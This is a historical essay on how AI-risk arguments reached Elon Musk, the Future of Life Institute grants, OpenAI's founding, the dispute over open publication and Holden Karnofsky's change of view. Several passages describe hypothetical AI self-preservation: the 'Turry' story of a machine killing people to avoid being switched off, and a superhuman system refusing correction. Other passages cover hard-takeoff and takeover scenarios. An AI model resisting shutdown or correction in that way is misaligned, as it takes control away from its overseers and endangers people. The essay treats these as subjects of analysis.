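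Urban's main story is a version of Bostrom's paperclip example, about a machine with a robotic arm called Turry. A small start-up builds her to write as many convincingly handwritten notes as possible, each reading "We love our customers." Turry becomes far more intelligent than the company expected and kills everyone, because people might switch her off and she can use the materials for more notes.

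Urban also used Yudkowsky's comparison of the village idiot with Einstein. He quoted Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition, but was not keen to let humanity's fate depend on a computer's interpretation of it.

The community's ideas reached a popular audience within months of Bostrom's book, through Urban, a blogger who had read it. Musk recommended Urban's essays on Twitter and later that year invited him to write about Musk's companies. An independent blogger with a distinctive style could probably reach that audience better than a forum whose members expected newcomers to have read the Sequences. But Urban had not left LessWrong to start his blog, so his success doesn't show that the forum's break-up helped the ideas spread.

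### What the newspapers printed

Musk's demon remark made headlines. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured AI coverage in the *New York Times*. They collected more than three million articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in total.

Three paid workers read each paragraph and rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked any specific hopes or fears from a list that appeared in it. One fear, "loss of control", covered people losing control of powerful AI systems, as in the *Terminator* films.

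- The share of articles mentioning AI rose sharply from late 2009.
- Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years.
- Loss of control appeared in more than three times as large a share of AI articles in recent years as in the 1980s.

The third result rests on little data, because the workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph removed these errors but missed 41% of the real cases. But they found a similar rise in fear of losing control in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, using a program trained on the newspaper paragraphs.

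The study doesn't isolate Musk's effect. The boom in coverage started almost five years before his first warnings, and Fast and Horvitz thought the causes might include progress in neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel that Horvitz had chaired with Selman. This supports the view that AI was becoming news anyway. Musk more plausibly affected what people worried about. A 2015 article quoted in the study explains why AI made "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worry.

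### The charge of alarmism

Some AI researchers were irritated. In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people saw progress in one part of AI and imagined that a machine with its own intentions must be close. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

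Even a researcher funded by Musk's programme made this kind of complaint. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, won $69,000 for a meeting on AI and jobs. In his proposal, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, he promised an informed discussion in place of the "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts" in the mainstream media.

FLI tried to separate its work from the films. Tegmark said the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues", not that it would happen. Musk, FLI's largest donor, probably made this separation harder, since he had mentioned *Terminator* on CNBC and would do so again in court. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell answered Ng with a better analogy, comparing AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

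Brooks and Ng had a good case against Musk's imagery and his five-year deadline. Their case was weaker against Bostrom's book, which argues that a machine can do harm without malice and treats the date of its arrival as uncertain. But few people had read the book, while most had heard about Musk's demon. Musk's fame spread the concern to people Bostrom couldn't reach, but it also gave critics an easier version to attack. Fast and Horvitz's figures suggest that press coverage of AI was mostly optimistic, at least in the *New York Times*.

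### How FLI chose the projects

Musk said he was giving the money because of the open letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, as quoted by Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The letter may have persuaded him that respectable scientists would work on the problem if someone paid them. It can hardly have persuaded him that the problem was real, since he had called AI the biggest threat to humanity three months earlier.

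FLI invited proposals soon afterwards, guided by the research priorities document from the conference. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million, and 16 reviewers assessed the proposals. After two rounds, FLI announced 37 grants on 1 July 2015, about one for every eight applicants.

Musk had limited the first round to $6 million, which FLI had to spend evenly over three years, so every project that finished early would leave some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, partly to get round this problem and partly to support good proposals that would otherwise have gone unfunded (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

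Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choices but not with every part of the process. FLI advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and it capped university overheads at 15%. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was one reason the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress that had alarmed Musk.

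### Who got the money

The annual report names every recipient. The listed amounts add up to $6.7 million, although the report gives the total as $7.1 million. The grants break down as follows.

| Recipients | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2 | $299,310 | 4% |
| FHI | 2 | $1,727,212 | 26% |
| Others from the community | 5 | $389,477 | 6% |
| Other researchers, nearly all at universities | 28 | $4,288,831 | 64% |

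The five others are Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality; Jacob Steinhardt, who was running a summer programme in rationality; Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism; and Paul Christiano and Kaj Sotala, two researchers who had posted on LessWrong. Reclassifying the few borderline cases would change the community's share by only a few percentage points.

The community's 36% share depends heavily on one grant. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would share, more than four times the next largest grant, which went to Russell. Without Bostrom's grant, the community received 18% of the remaining money. MIRI, which had worked on the problem the longest, got less than Russell.

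The people running the programme had close ties to some of the winners. Fortune (2015) reported that Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, oversaw the grants for FLI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that its staff had friends, former colleagues and housemates among the applicants or their organisations. Few people outside that circle had worked on the long-term problem, so these ties don't prove favouritism. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety field, but its own ties meant it was not an independent judge.

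One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to Katja Grace for AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant and another $8,700 from FHI were enough to fund a part-time researcher until September 2016.

MIRI's ideas also had more influence on the research Musk funded than its share of the money suggests. Its larger grant was partly for mathematical models of "corrigible" systems, which don't resist correction. A Cambridge project planned to write software for studying the Gödel problem, which MIRI had been working on. IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, won $196,650 from Musk's programme to try the opposite approach. Its researchers thought that mathematical proofs relied on unrealistic assumptions, and proposed to let a system change itself in small, reversible steps and test each change against experience.

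Most of the university projects had less to do with superintelligence. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University wanted AI systems to recognize situations their designers had not foreseen, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted them to explain their decisions. Researchers could value this work, and sign the open letter, without accepting the AI risk argument.

FLI was trying to bring academics into the field, so the large university share is a sign of its success rather than of the community's lost influence. The view that influence had passed to institutions still fits this case well, because Musk learned of the danger through private contacts and a book, and a new institute with an academic panel distributed his money.

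A livelier LessWrong would probably not have changed Musk's views or his choice of FLI, but it might have produced more people able to apply for the money. Christiano and Sotala had both been writing there for years before they won their grants, while someone who joined in 2013 or 2014 would barely have had time to prepare a proposal. If the forum's decline reduced the number of capable applicants, the effect would have been small in 2015 and larger in later grant rounds.

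## The founding of OpenAI and the dispute over openness, 2015 to 2016

OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as its co-chairs. Altman was also running Y Combinator at the time, a company that funds and advises start-ups. Both men had warned that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and they now proposed to build it and share it as widely as possible. Within a week, Scott Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that sharing it could be a disaster. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Alexander's post to Musk on 2 January 2016.

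The founders' private messages are public because Musk and OpenAI later went to court. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, collects many of them in chronological order. Each side selected some of the messages to support its own case, so the record has gaps. But the founders wrote them in 2015 and 2016, before the lawsuit, so they were not writing to influence it.

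### Altman's posts on machine intelligence

Altman explained his fears in two blog posts in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He gave much the same reasons as Bostrom, including instrumental convergence and the chance of a hard takeoff, though he used neither term. He thought a machine could wipe people out without malice, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. He also thought progress might look slow for years and then suddenly "go vertical".

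Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic, so he probably took some of this from Bostrom. He also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked governments to regulate the technology. His main proposals were:

- **Monitoring.** A new agency would look for groups that were building or using such systems, and companies would periodically show it what their systems could do.
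- **Safeguards.** Beyond a certain level of ability, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement.
- **Built-in rules.** The first superhuman system would have to avoid harming humanity, detect rival systems without acting against them, and otherwise leave the world alone.
- **Money.** Groups that complied would get generous funding, especially for safety research.

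Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules into a machine. People at MIRI had spent years explaining why this would be hard, and he could have heard it from them directly. He thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for reading drafts of both posts, so the two were in contact a few months before Altman proposed OpenAI. The thanks don't show what Muehlhauser told him. Altman also thanked Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell for reading drafts, and gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded a rival laboratory, Anthropic.

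Altman also wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because he thought the first superhuman system would matter so much. The AI risk argument can thus become a reason to race, because if the first system settles humanity's future, anyone who trusts himself more than his rivals will want to build it before they do. Yudkowsky's institute had reasoned in much the same way when it set out to build a friendly AI as fast as possible, an aim it later gave up.

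### The plan for a laboratory

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the researchers would earn as much as people at a successful start-up. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

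Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. He aimed to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he considered the safest kind of future. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five others would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman also had a letter on regulation, but preferred to hold it back until the laboratory was running. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

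Before the launch, Altman also held a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss the idea. The guests included Musk, Amodei and Paul Christiano, a researcher and former LessWrong writer who won one of Musk's grants that summer. Nobody from MIRI seems to have been there.

By 20 November Altman planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity, and for the researchers' contracts to refer to this rule. Musk objected to the tie with YC and to the financial structure, but didn't comment on the safety rule. OpenAI (2024) published this email exchange to show that Musk had questioned the non-profit from the start, so it probably didn't choose the email about the rule to make its founders look careful.

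Some of these ideas agree with what the community had been saying, and others don't:

| The founders' idea | How it compares with the community's arguments |
|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone without malice | The same argument |
| Safety is a basic requirement | Agrees |
| The technology should benefit the whole world | Agrees; Bostrom's book makes a similar recommendation |
| The board must approve dangerous releases | Agrees in part |
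| Build general AI before Google does | Conflicts with warnings about racing |
| Put AI in as many hands as possible | Assumes that people will be able to control it |

The board rule is only partly consistent with the AI risk argument because it covered releasing a technology, not building or running it. According to that argument, a powerful system with the wrong goal is dangerous as soon as somebody switches it on, even if its designers never publish the code.

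The plan to beat Google was a sharper break. Bostrom had warned in *Superintelligence* that teams in a close race would cut back on safety, because a careful team might lose to a careless one. Altman reasoned that AI would arrive whatever he did, so a well-meaning group might as well build it. He didn't mention in his email of 25 May that a new competitor could also make the existing ones hurry.

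In December, the founders drafted a public announcement that was mostly about power. In his opening paragraphs, Musk called for AI to be an extension of "all individual human wills" and warned against letting it become too concentrated. Altman's version was similar, and neither mentioned safety or the chance that people might lose control of AI. Musk said the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. The organisers of the 2015 open letter had also kept the more alarming parts of their case out of the text that most people would read.

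Greg Brockman, who was recruiting the first staff, hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group". By the morning of the launch, this was already unlikely. Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" the next day, and proposed paying each person $100,000 to $200,000 more a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid looking hopeless beside Google and Facebook. That afternoon he told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side.

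### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reproduces a tweet of 3 February 2023 in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable took the idea seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

The Spectator repeats the last of these claims as plain praise. The full tweet reads more like a taunt, because Yudkowsky thought AGI would probably kill everyone and had been blaming people like Altman for building it.

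Altman's taunt may still be true, since he was in a better position than almost anyone to know why he started OpenAI. His claim about DeepMind holds up fairly well, because Yudkowsky probably introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. But in his posts from 2015, Altman praised Bostrom and thanked Muehlhauser without mentioning Yudkowsky. The founders' emails from that year are about Google, DeepMind, salaries and structure, and nothing in them suggests that anyone asked Yudkowsky whether to start a laboratory.

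Yudkowsky could have been indirectly critical to OpenAI's founding. If he helped DeepMind get its first investor, he helped create the company whose sale to Google gave Altman and Musk a rival to fear. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Thiel and Altman talked about DeepMind's progress. Yudkowsky's ideas also reached Altman through Bostrom's book.

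The quotation site Quotewise reproduces Yudkowsky's own account of how OpenAI began. He recalled a conference on the looming risk of an AI disaster and said that it led to OpenAI, "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He presumably meant the Puerto Rico conference, which Musk attended. But Altman made his proposal more than four months later and gave a different reason for it.

The community's arguments most likely persuaded Altman that AGI was important enough to fight over, and Google's lead most likely persuaded him to start a laboratory. That counts as influence by the definition used here, even though people who accepted the community's view of the problem chose a response that the community thought was harmful.

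### Alexander's case against open AI

Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on 17 December. It opens with H. G. Wells, who predicted atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and imagines that a group of powerful people take him seriously and worry that one country will get the bomb first and rule the world. In 1920 they start their own Manhattan Project and invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a small mistake in building it blows up half the planet. To prevent any country from having a monopoly, they post the instructions to every household, and within a week everyone is dead. Altman had used the words "Manhattan Project" to Musk in May, though Alexander had no way of knowing this.

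He was criticizing an interview that Musk and Altman had given to the journalist Steven Levy. Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower "Dr. Evil" by giving its work away. Altman replied that most people are good and can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He also said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

Alexander thought they were worrying about the wrong doctor. If Dr. Evil could control a superintelligence at all, humanity would already have solved the hardest problem, and Alexander would "cry tears of joy". He proposed a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. The argument then goes as follows:

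1. Building an AI without testing it is quicker than building one and testing it for years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race.
2. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might get if the best researchers understand the danger and join him.
3. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing.
4. Open publication therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI advances.

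How bad this would be depends on takeoff speed. Alexander agreed that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly, because many groups would then have systems of roughly equal ability and people could correct them along the way. The main worry would be who controlled them. In a hard takeoff, a machine might go from being as smart as a cow to building a ring around the sun within a month, leaving almost no time in which ordinary people owned useful AIs that could restrain one another.

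He gave two main reasons to expect a hard takeoff. The first was that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. If you scored animals by how much evolutionary work they took, he suggested, a cow might get 90, a chimpanzee 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and a modern human 100, with nearly all the practical difference coming at the very top of the scale. The second was that he thought human intelligence had stopped where it did for silly reasons, such as the width of the birth canal. Computers don't have that limit, so programmers who had built an AI as intelligent as a cow might get the rest of the way largely by adding more simulated neurons.

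This speed makes the control problem harder. Excellent engineers have worked on Google Maps for years, and it still occasionally directs a driver over a cliff. Google then fixes the program, but a superhuman system might refuse the fix. Alexander compared this to how people would fight aliens who announced that they had created humanity, that they had meant people to eat their own children, and that everyone should line up for the gene they had left out. Developers would therefore have to test a system while it was still only about as intelligent as a cow, and they would not have time to do this if anyone could download the program and scale it up.

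The evolutionary evidence is the weakest part of the post. People got from spears to nuclear weapons mostly by building up knowledge and passing it on, with little change in their brains, so the speed of that step is weaker evidence about intelligence than Alexander suggested. Robin Hanson had been making related objections to Yudkowsky since 2008. There is also no obvious reason to expect engineers to be slow at the same steps as evolution.

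But rejecting hard takeoff answers only part of the post, because the race between the two doctors doesn't depend on a takeoff that lasts a month. If careful work takes two years longer than careless work, Dr. Good can still lose his lead by publishing the results.

Alexander also asked what OpenAI was protecting people from. He noted that Microsoft had once seemed certain to dominate computing before Apple and Google overtook it, and that governments could break up a company that grew too powerful. If someone's AI could defeat the American military before anyone noticed, that would be a hard takeoff, and he thought giving everyone the technology would then be mad. If Google secretly took over the world, he would prefer constitutional government, but he considered rule by Larry Page better than extinction.

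He dealt with all this rather quickly and gave no probability for either disaster. A reader who thinks extinction is very unlikely and a corporate dictatorship fairly likely could accept most of his reasoning and still side with Musk.

Alexander was also arguing against a more extreme policy than the one the founders had discussed among themselves. He ended by hoping they would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had proposed such a process four weeks earlier. Splinter's *What we need Elon Musk's billion-dollar AI non-profit to actually do* reports a public promise to release everything except what could pose a safety risk. But Altman had mentioned no such exception when Levy asked him, so Alexander's reading was reasonable.

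His guess about motives was better. He was puzzled that Musk, Altman and Thiel had all become involved in OpenAI despite knowing Bostrom's arguments. People in the field had told him that the competition was heating up, and he suspected that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who saw no other way to keep up. Musk's message to the staff on launch day fits this explanation well.

### Fifty-nine minutes on 2 January

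Hassabis's email reached Musk sixteen days after the post appeared. The compilation on LessWrong leaves out the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails published a version in August 2026, from the documents in *Musk v. Altman*, that identifies him. In Pacific time, the exchange went like this:

- **8:12 a.m.** Hassabis emails Musk.
- **8:18 a.m.** Musk forwards the email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the deep learning researcher who had just joined OpenAI from Google.
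- **9:06 a.m.** Sutskever replies.
- **9:11 a.m.** Musk answers him: "Yup".

Hassabis congratulated Musk on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, then wrote that giving AI away would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to Alexander's post for some of the more obvious points, said he assumed Musk had already seen it, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

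He had a stake in the answer because the two laboratories were competing for the same researchers, and many researchers like to publish. If OpenAI stopped promising to share everything, DeepMind would find it easier to hire. He used the post because it was clear and someone else had already written it. He doesn't seem to have learned anything from it, since he told Musk that it left out other important considerations.

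Sutskever had understood the argument, which he summarised as a worry about a hard takeoff in which safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and open publication helps someone "unscrupulous" who has a great deal of hardware. Alexander was more worried about people who were in a hurry. Sutskever wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said that "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

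An essay on a psychiatrist's personal blog reached the people running OpenAI, and Sutskever, one of its founders, answered it within an hour. That was remarkable access by the standard of this history. His short reply three times used the expression "hard takeoff", which came from the community's arguments of the previous decade, and this is strong evidence that both the term and the argument had spread.

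The evidence that the post changed a decision is much weaker. In June, Altman already expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to publish, and in November he proposed the board's veto. Sutskever went somewhat further and was prepared to withhold the science in general, not just a particular dangerous technology. He may have reached that view while reading Alexander, but 48 minutes is a short time to change a laboratory's policy, and he wrote as if explaining a position he already held.

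In March 2016 a fact-checker at *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He proposed answering that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". This was more cautious than what Altman had told Levy in December. Brockman answered a second question by saying that many agents of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check, the claim that Alexander had spent much of his post attacking. Musk approved both answers.

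OpenAI did not slow down either. In February Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating a general AI within two or three years probably exceeded 10%. He wanted OpenAI to produce something significant in six to nine months, and said that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He accused DeepMind of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever still described Musk as afraid that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". People who feared such a dictatorship had little reason to accept Alexander's view that a careless builder was worse than a dictator.

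Musk later seemed to forget what he had agreed to. In a tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), he complained that he had named the company "Open" AI because it was meant to be open source, and that it had become closed and devoted to profit. But in 2016 Sutskever had given him a different meaning for the name, and Musk had accepted it with a single "Yup" on a Saturday morning. That short reply doesn't prove he had considered the question carefully, and his later complaint was also about money and Microsoft.

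Openness had attracted staff to OpenAI in 2016, and Altman's reasons for it were still partly competitive after the company had become much more secretive. The programmer Simon Willison has posted another document from the court case, an October 2022 email in which Altman proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to find funding.

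### What should be open

Alexander had treated openness as one decision, but Bostrom (2016) divided it into several in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. A laboratory can be open about its code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, goals, or the abilities of its systems. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work that directly addressed the subject.

He thought that openness was mostly good in the short term, because more people could use the software, and that openness about safety techniques and goals would probably remain good. He worried more about sharing code and science in the last stages before someone built a superintelligent system, when many laboratories with the same knowledge would be close behind the leader. Suppose that making the system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A leader who is a year ahead can do that work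 and still finish first, but one who is a month ahead would have to let somebody else go first. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. This is the same predicament as Dr. Good's, and it doesn't depend on a one-month takeoff.

Bostrom also replied to the idea that many AIs would restrain one another. If laboratories copied each other's code, all their systems might share the same flaw. And competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived beside them.

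On the concentration of power he was closer to Musk, whom he quoted. He agreed that openness would make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI. But he pointed out that it could also improve the chances of a very small group, and gave a simple model to explain why. Suppose that an AI requires *k* key ideas and that each researcher finds any one of them at a rate of *r* a year. After *y* years:

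> Chance that one person has all the ideas = (1 − e^(−ry))^k
>
> Chance that a team of *n* has all the ideas = (1 − e^(−rny))^k

Suppose there are five ideas to find, the team has ten people, and *ry* is 0.1. One person working alone has about one chance in 128,000 of finding all five, while the team has about one in ten, so the team is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed. If everyone publishes and only one idea is still missing, the person's chance is about 10% and the team's is 63%, so the team is less than seven times as likely to succeed. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it illustrates why publishing can help a person in a garage more than it helps a government.

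Bostrom called his analysis preliminary and didn't conclude that OpenAI was a mistake. Whether it was depends partly on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive now have a reason to want a powerful AI that might cure them to arrive soon, even at some extra risk to later generations. Bostrom thanked all three of DeepMind's founders for comments and none of OpenAI's. DeepMind had an obvious interest in the argument that openness, its new rival's main selling point, was dangerous, though this doesn't make Bostrom's arguments worse.

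Victoria Krakovna, one of the founders of FLI, suggested a compromise in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016). She wrote that complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed "really bad", and proposed different rules for different kinds of information. She thought strategic information, such as a company's goals, its forecasts and the members of its ethics board, should generally be public. (DeepMind was still refusing to name the members of its ethics board.) She considered papers and data useful to other researchers and less dangerous than code, because it is often difficult to reproduce a neural network from a paper. She argued that publishing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it.

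Krakovna also proposed that a company publish the code that defines a system's goal but withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check whether the goal represented society's values. This would work well if somebody had written the goal in a readable form, but less well if the system had learned it from examples, or if, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued, a goal that looks fine can still lead to catastrophe. She admitted that outsiders would struggle to verify how much a company was sharing, but saw little harm in the leading laboratories agreeing on guidelines.

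### Whether a busy forum would have helped

In November 2016, Anna Salamon worried that people scattered across many sites could no longer build on each other's arguments, but on this question they did. Krakovna cited Alexander's post, Bostrom's paper and a published reply to Alexander. The Future of Life Institute republished Alexander's essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, for its own readers. The discussion also returned to LessWrong, where a post called *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* cited both Alexander and Bostrom and argued that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been alone. But this discussion was unusually easy to follow, because it concerned a famous new company and began with a well-known blogger.

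Alexander's post drew 798 comments, though not all were on topic. That was nearly half as many as LessWrong's reading group on *Superintelligence* had collected in 29 weeks. In December 2015 LessWrong's remaining members were discussing whether to close the site. An essay published there that month would probably have had fewer readers, and Hassabis might never have seen it. This is decent evidence that dispersal helped, at least with getting an argument in front of powerful people. But Alexander had become a well-known writer on LessWrong before he started Slate Star Codex, and Jaan Tallinn was apparently not embarrassed to send Karnofsky a link to a LessWrong essay in 2011.

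The founders discussed the plan by email and over dinner for more than six months before the launch, so hardly any outsider could have criticised it. By the time Alexander wrote, they had raised the money, hired the staff and told the press. Muehlhauser and Christiano were better placed to object than any forum would have been, but there is no record of what they said to Altman about racing or openness.

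A thriving forum might have produced a good analysis of openness in AI that Altman could have read in the spring of 2015 instead of in 2016. But Bostrom found no academic treatment of the question, which suggests that the forum's busy years before 2013 had not led to one either.

The clearer loss was that the public could not read Sutskever's reply to Alexander, which stayed in a handful of inboxes until the lawsuit. Alexander's commenters would have quickly asked who would decide that AI had become close enough to stop publishing, and what good stopping would do once rivals had read everything up to that point. Sutskever probably would not have answered them in public, since he had just explained that sharing everything was good for recruitment.

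## Philanthropic money and laboratory research, 2015 to 2017

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, advised donors against supporting Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. By the end of 2017 he was leading the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had promised more than $4 million to the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, and $30 million to OpenAI. Researchers at Google and OpenAI had also begun to treat AI safety as ordinary technical work. If influence had already passed from LessWrong to institutions, the shift should be easiest to see in these, because they had money and laboratories.

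### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened, from people he met while starting GiveWell, including Carl Shulman, whose work Bostrom later used. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky called the risks of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed at them, but he didn't think donating to the Institute was a good use of money.

Two years later, Karnofsky explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted the essay only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there. The forum had just had its busiest month. In 2012 a sceptical funder could reach nearly everyone who cared about AI risk through one website, the kind of shared conversation whose loss Anna Salamon later regretted.

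He made three main objections to the Institute's case:

- **Safe goals would probably fail.** Suppose the Institute designed an AI with goals it believed were safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked its reasoning. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.
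- **AI could be a tool.** This was the Google Maps argument he had tried on Jaan Tallinn in 2011. He now called a program that only reports the best action a tool, and one that carries it out an agent. He thought almost all software could run as a tool, and that the Institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.
- **The scenario was too specific.** He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless.

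He was just as critical of the Institute as an organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and made little effort to test its own abilities. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its new director, read a draft and largely agreed with the criticism of its management. He wrote in the comments that many of the missing basics, such as a donor database and a strategic plan, were covered in *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

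The forum also produced a good answer to the point about tools. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described how he automates his own work. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act without asking him. If he is typical, people will turn even safe tools into agents to save themselves trouble.

Karnofsky warned that posting comments was unlikely to change his mind, because he might not have time to read them all. But he promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply from the Institute. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both replied on LessWrong that summer.

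### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of this work. He gave the details in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. His posts from 2010 and 2012 confirm his earlier scepticism, though people's memories of why they changed their minds are often unreliable.

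His main concern in 2012 had been that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's argument. He assumed that computer scientists had strong objections they weren't bothering to explain, and guessed that one was the distinction between tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

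GiveWell began a short investigation in January 2014. Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and he didn't see any AI researcher make the argument he had made about tools.

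According to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), GiveWell's staff paused their investigation when they learned of the Puerto Rico conference, then attended it. Karnofsky called the conference "another major update". It convinced him that the strong hidden objections he had imagined did not exist.

He didn't read the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom. GiveWell argued that the letter was a reason for concern either way. If the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, experts took the danger seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger weren't doing so. This argument is a little too convenient, because careless signatures would be evidence that researchers had neglected the question, but not that the danger was real.

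Progress in AI also weakened Karnofsky's objection about tools. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, so this method may produce agents more easily than tools. Karnofsky had also counted on tools being transparent, but deep learning made it hard to see why a system had reached its answer. He could have learned all this from ordinary machine learning research, which somewhat supports the view that the community mattered less than the technology.

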